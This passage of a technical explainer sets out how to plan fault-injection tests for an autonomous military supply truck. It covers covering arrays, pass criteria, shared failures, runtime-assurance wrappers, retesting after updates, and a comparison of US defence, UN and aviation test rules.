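1. Take two whole numbers, x and y, from 0 to 4.
2. Give the camera the value x, the lidar y, the localiser x + y, the detector x + 2y, the planner x + 3y and the monitor x + 4y. Subtract 5 from each until it is below 5.
3. Read 1 as intact, 2 as missing, 3 as delayed and 4 as wrong. A 0 leaves the choice to the tester, who sets the module to intact.
4. Repeat for all 25 choices of x and y, and drop x = y = 0, which says nothing about any module.

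Because 5 is a prime number, any two modules go through all 25 pairs of values exactly once, including the 16 pairs that stand for real states. Four of the runs look like this:

| x, y | Camera | Lidar | Localiser | Detector | Planner | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | Intact | Intact | Missing | Delayed | Wrong | Intact |
| 1, 2 | Intact | Missing | Delayed | Intact | Missing | Wrong |
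| 2, 3 | Missing | Delayed | Intact | Delayed | Intact | Wrong |
| 3, 4 | Delayed | Wrong | Missing | Intact | Intact | Wrong |

Programs that search for covering arrays can do slightly better, with about 20 runs. Either way, the tester runs far fewer than 154 combinations but gives up a lot in exchange.

The worst loss is that no run contains only one or two faults. Of the 24 runs, one has no fault, five have three, fifteen have four and three have five. The array includes "camera missing, detector delayed" only alongside other faults, and a severe fault can hide a subtle one. In 12 of the runs, the lidar, the planner or the monitor is missing. The truck should stop for that reason alone, so the tester learns nothing about the other faults in those runs.

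Each pair of faults also occurs only once, so a pair that causes a crash in one run out of ten will probably go undetected. If a run with four faults crashes, the tester still has to find the cause, which can mean testing ten more combinations, four with a single fault and six with a pair.

The array is therefore good for finding software that hangs, unexpected messages and alarms that never sound. For the truck, it suits tests on real hardware, where runs are expensive. It can't replace the 46,200 simulated runs for measuring crash rates. Covering every combination of three modules takes at least 4³ = 64 runs, and 64 is enough for six modules, but each run would still contain too many faults.

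### Pass criteria, set before the first run

A tester who sets the criteria after seeing the results will be tempted to fit them to the truck. For this plan, every run ends in one of four ways:

- **Delivery.** The truck reaches the outpost within two hours without colliding or leaving the road.
- **Safe stop.** The truck stops on the road without colliding, and an alarm reaches the remote supervisor within two seconds.
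- **Silent stop.** The truck stops without colliding, but no alarm arrives. The supervisor finds out when the truck fails to turn up.
- **Dangerous failure.** The truck collides or leaves the road, with or without an alarm.

What the truck should do depends on the fault. Without its lidar it can't detect obstacles or find its position, so it has to stop. Without its camera it can still use the lidar to stop for obstacles, and might continue at 2.5 metres per second. At that speed, the 13-kilometre route takes about an hour and a half, which is within the limit.

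| Condition, 300 runs each | Deliveries | Silent stops | Dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | At least 285 | 0 | 0 |
| Faults the truck should survive, such as a missing camera | At least 240 | 0 | 0 |
| Faults that should stop it, such as a missing lidar | None required; at least 297 safe stops | At most 3 | 0 |

These numbers are hypothetical, and the truck's owners would have to choose their own. With 240 deliveries in 300 runs, the tester can be fairly confident that the true rate is above 75%. The first row also limits needless stops to 15. The plan should name the places where stopping counts as a failure, such as a narrow bridge with a convoy behind the truck.

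An attack that floods the truck's network may also block its alarm. The truck should therefore send a short "all well" message every second, and the supervisor's console should raise an alarm if the messages stop.

The plan also has to specify what happens after a dangerous failure. It can allow one failure if the number of runs rises from 299 to 473, or two if it rises to 628, but the tester has to choose one of these rules beforehand. If the tester starts with 299 runs and adds 174 more after a single crash to try to meet the 473-run rule, a truck with a true crash rate of 1% passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. If the developers change the software to remove the cause of a failure, the count of runs starts again from zero.

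### One event, several faults

Suppose each module fails independently on one drive in 1,000. Any two modules then fail on the same drive about once in 67,000 drives. If the camera and the lidar share a mast, and something hits the mast on one drive in 10,000, that is almost seven times as likely as two modules failing by coincidence. The plan therefore needs a list of what the modules share. In this version of the truck, the localiser, the detector and the planner run on the same computer.

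| Event | What the tester injects |
|---|---|
| A fragment cuts the mast | Camera and lidar missing from the same moment |
| A blast bends the mast | Camera images and lidar points turned by the same angle |
| The shared computer fails | Localiser, detector and planner missing |
| The shared computer overheats | All three delayed, by amounts that vary |
| The power dips | All six modules restart, in a different order each time |
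| An intruder enters the network | One person missing from the list, positions delayed and alarms blocked |

The cut mast is already one of the 135 pairs. The bent mast also involves two modules, but their angles have to match, as they would after real damage. The other four events involve three or more modules, so they aren't in the matrix of pairs. At 300 runs each, the six events add 1,800 runs to the plan.

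The test plan should check backups separately. *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024), a Department of Defense manual on how systems withstand attack and how well weapons work, tells testers to evaluate any backup systems and report whether the attack affected them too.

### A dead safety monitor

The monitor can fail in two ways. If it stops sending commands, the brakes should engage automatically, and the tester can see whether they do. If it passes every command without checking it, the truck drives normally. In the 300 runs with only this second fault, the truck will therefore do about as well as the baseline, but that doesn't show the fault is harmless. Its effect appears only when something else also fails, for example when the detector misses a person the monitor should have caught.

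For those pairs, the plan should require the truck to detect the dead monitor before it leaves the depot. Requiring no crashes would be unreasonable, because the truck's last safeguard is gone. To check the monitor, the planner sends a command that exceeds the speed limit while the brakes are on, and the truck may depart only if the monitor refuses the command.

The truck's protection depends heavily on how often this check is done. Suppose the monitor fails on average once in 1,000 drives. If a mechanic checks it every 100 drives, a failure goes unnoticed for about 50 drives on average, so the truck is unprotected on about 5% of all drives. If a mechanic checks it before every drive, the truck is unprotected only for the rest of the drive on which the monitor fails.

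### From simulation to the bench to the road

Testers should start where a crash costs nothing and move on when they have fixed what they can find there.

| Stage | Work | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, first pass | 154 combinations, 50 runs each | 7,700 |
| Simulation, full | Repaired truck, 154 combinations and six shared events, 300 runs each | 48,000 |
| Bench | The 24 array runs, ten times each, and 18 single faults, 20 times each | 600 |
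| Live trial | 12 selected faults, ten runs each, and 30 runs without a fault | 150 |

On the bench, the truck's real computers, cables and software receive simulated sensor data. Engineers can pull a plug, corrupt the weight file or cut the power. They may find that the planner takes three seconds to restart, not the one second set in the simulator. The bench runs in real time, so the tester keeps the scenarios short. At five minutes each, the 600 runs take 50 hours.

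Live trials are too few to measure a low crash rate. Even with no crash in the 120 runs with faults, the tester can rule out only a rate above about 2.5%, and only for that mixture of faults. The live trials are mainly useful for checking the simulator. If the simulator predicts that the truck stops in 7.5 metres after losing its lidar, but the real truck needs 11 on a dirt road, every simulated result that depends on braking is in doubt. For the live trials, the tester should choose the 12 faults where the simulator is least trustworthy or the truck passed by the smallest margin.

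When an event is too dangerous or expensive to stage, a tester can simulate it with what the survivability manual calls a white card. For example, a referee tells the supervisor that the truck has lost its detector and watches what the supervisor does. This tests the people without damaging anything, but it doesn't show how the truck itself would react.

Porter and colleagues suggest a way to continue testing after the trials, which they call graded autonomy. They intend it for systems that are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate credibly, and compare it to the training of doctors. The military first fields the least risky capability under supervision. Meanwhile, the system works out and records what it would have done with riskier ones, and testers use those records to decide when to allow more. The truck could start by carrying water on a closed road in daylight, with a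 driver aboard. Its software could also calculate, without acting on the result, what it would have done if the camera had failed at that moment.

### Runtime assurance during live trials

Runtime assurance protects a live trial from the faults that the tester injects. In the 2025 guidebook, the supervising program is a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomous software. The wrapper doesn't depend on how the software inside works, so testers can use the same one for different versions of the planner. According to the guidebook, this approach allows more aggressive exploratory testing, and its main drawback is added complexity.

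For the truck, the wrapper could be a small separate computer that brakes whenever the free distance ahead falls to

d = v·t + v² / (2a) + m

where v is the speed, t the time before the brakes act, a the deceleration and m a safety margin. At 5 metres per second, with half a second of delay, a deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared and a margin of 2 metres, it has to brake at 2.5 + 5 + 2 = 9.5 metres. At 1.5 metres per second, 3.2 metres is enough. Early trials should therefore be slow, which also leaves more room for a wrong assumption about the brakes.

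The wrapper must not share parts with the truck's own safety monitor. If both use the same lidar, a trial that removes the lidar disables both and leaves the tester with nothing to stop the truck. The wrapper needs its own distance sensor, power supply and connection to the brakes, and somebody standing nearby needs a remote stop button.

An intervention by the wrapper can't count as a pass. The truck might have stopped by itself half a second later, or it might have hit the obstacle. The tester can load the recorded situation into the simulator and continue the drive without the wrapper, but should count the run as a dangerous failure unless the simulated truck clearly stops in time. If the truck goes into service without the wrapper, the risk estimate should also include the crashes the wrapper prevented.

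### Which updates force a repeat

Even if only the detector's weights change, every combination in which the detector still sends a list needs new runs, because the list now comes from the new network. This includes combinations in which the injector delays the list or deletes a person from it. Only the 16 combinations with a missing detector, one single fault and 15 pairs, stay the same. The other 138 need 41,400 new runs, just 4,800 fewer than the original 46,200.

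A smaller first step is to repeat the baseline and the 18 single faults on the same routes with the same random numbers, which takes 5,700 runs. If the results have shifted, the tester runs the full matrix immediately. Otherwise the full matrix can wait until shortly before the update reaches the trucks, but the developers shouldn't skip it, because the first step would miss a problem that appears only with two faults.

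| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New detector weights | Node removal and bit errors in the detector, the 5,700 runs, then the matrix |
| Same weights in another number format or on another chip | Comparison of outputs on saved images, bit errors, the bench runs |
| New planner or monitor software | The full matrix and the bench runs |
| New sensor, mast, computer or wiring | The list of shared parts, then everything, including live trials |
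| New road or season | Baseline and single faults under the new conditions |
| New kind of attack | The attack cases, with a fresh search for the worst moment |

US rules require programmes to plan for retesting after changes but let them set the thresholds. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, requires the programme manager to set the criteria that trigger new tests after fielding. The test strategy must include a plan for monitoring changes in the design or the environment, such as new sensors and data feeds. The manual also tells testers to consider the effects of compressing a model or converting it for another platform. The survivability manual makes regression testing, which repeats earlier tests after a change, a recurring task at acquisition decisions. The 2025 guidebook advises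 automating the failure tests and rerunning them after code changes.

### What official guidance requires

None of the official documents compared here requires the whole plan. They include the two US manuals, the guidebook, a 2023 National Academies report on testing AI-enabled systems for the Air Force, United Nations Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping in cars, and CS-25, the European certification rules for large aeroplanes.

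| Document | Force | Position on degraded modules |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense guidebook, September 2025 | Advice | Recommends failure path testing, adversarial testing and runtime assurance |
| Department of Defense manual 5000.101, December 2024 | Binding within the department | Requires a mix of live and simulated testing that can explore failure and degraded states |
| Department of Defense manual 5000.99, December 2024 | Binding within the department | Requires survivability tests from parts up to whole systems; controlled damage is one example |
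| National Academies, 2023 | Advice | Cannot require tests |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Binding for approval of these cars where countries apply it | Requires a simulated fault in at least one unit |
| CS-25 | Binding for certification | Requires that no single failure can be catastrophic |

The guidebook comes closest to what a tester would do. In failure path testing, testers follow the sequences of events that could lead to an error. The guidebook's examples include network failures, slow responses, crashes and memory shortages, which correspond roughly to the missing and delayed states in the truck's matrix. Testers check whether the system reports the error, falls back on something else and degrades gracefully. But the guidebook says it "is not a directive", so a programme can ignore it.

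Under manual 5000.101, test organisations must combine the live system with simulation so that they can "explore failure states" and learn safely how the system performs in degraded states. They must also evaluate the consequences of potential errors. The manual doesn't specify which modules to degrade, how many at once or how often. It names combinatorial testing as one suitable technique and defines it as the systematic testing of all possible interactions between inputs, but it gives no rule for choosing between pairs, triples and all combinations. A programme could probably comply with far fewer than 154 combinations.

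The same manual excludes reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. It concentrates on AI that learns from labelled examples, as the truck's detector did. If the developers replaced the planner with one trained by reinforcement learning, the manual would not cover the new planner.

Manual 5000.99 applies to all the department's systems, with or without AI, and covers knock-on effects and coordinated attacks. It requires test plans for cooperative tests, in which testers openly look for critical weaknesses, and lists controlled damage as an example alongside penetration and blast tests. Because controlled damage is only an example, a programme might meet the requirement with other tests and never remove a module.

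The UN regulation is the most specific about faults. As adopted in 2020, it requires the approving authority to simulate an internal fault in at least one unit and check how the car reacts, but it excludes checks with several faults at the same time. It therefore has a counterpart to the 18 single faults in the truck's matrix but not to the 135 pairs, which a manufacturer can still test voluntarily.

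Aviation rules require a catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable", which, under the accompanying guidance, means about one per billion flight hours. By the same arithmetic as for the truck, showing this through tests alone would take about three billion hours without a failure. Engineers instead use fault trees and test the assumptions behind them, which is difficult for a neural network because nobody has a complete list of the ways it can fail.

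The US manuals may change soon. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), the Secretary of Defense ordered cuts to the office that wrote them, citing redundant functions. In July 2026 both manuals were still listed without amendments in the Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list under the department's new name. They were issued on 9 December 2024, the same day as the instruction they implement, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024). Cyber testing during development has had its own rules since February 2026, in the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026).

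The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) that the department's test policies were not fully consistent with leading companies' practices, which include involving testers early, testing in repeated rounds and using digital twins (detailed virtual copies of a system). The department told GAO in March 2026 that it planned to revise them by the end of the year. A programme writing its plan now should check whether the revised policies still require testers to explore degraded states.
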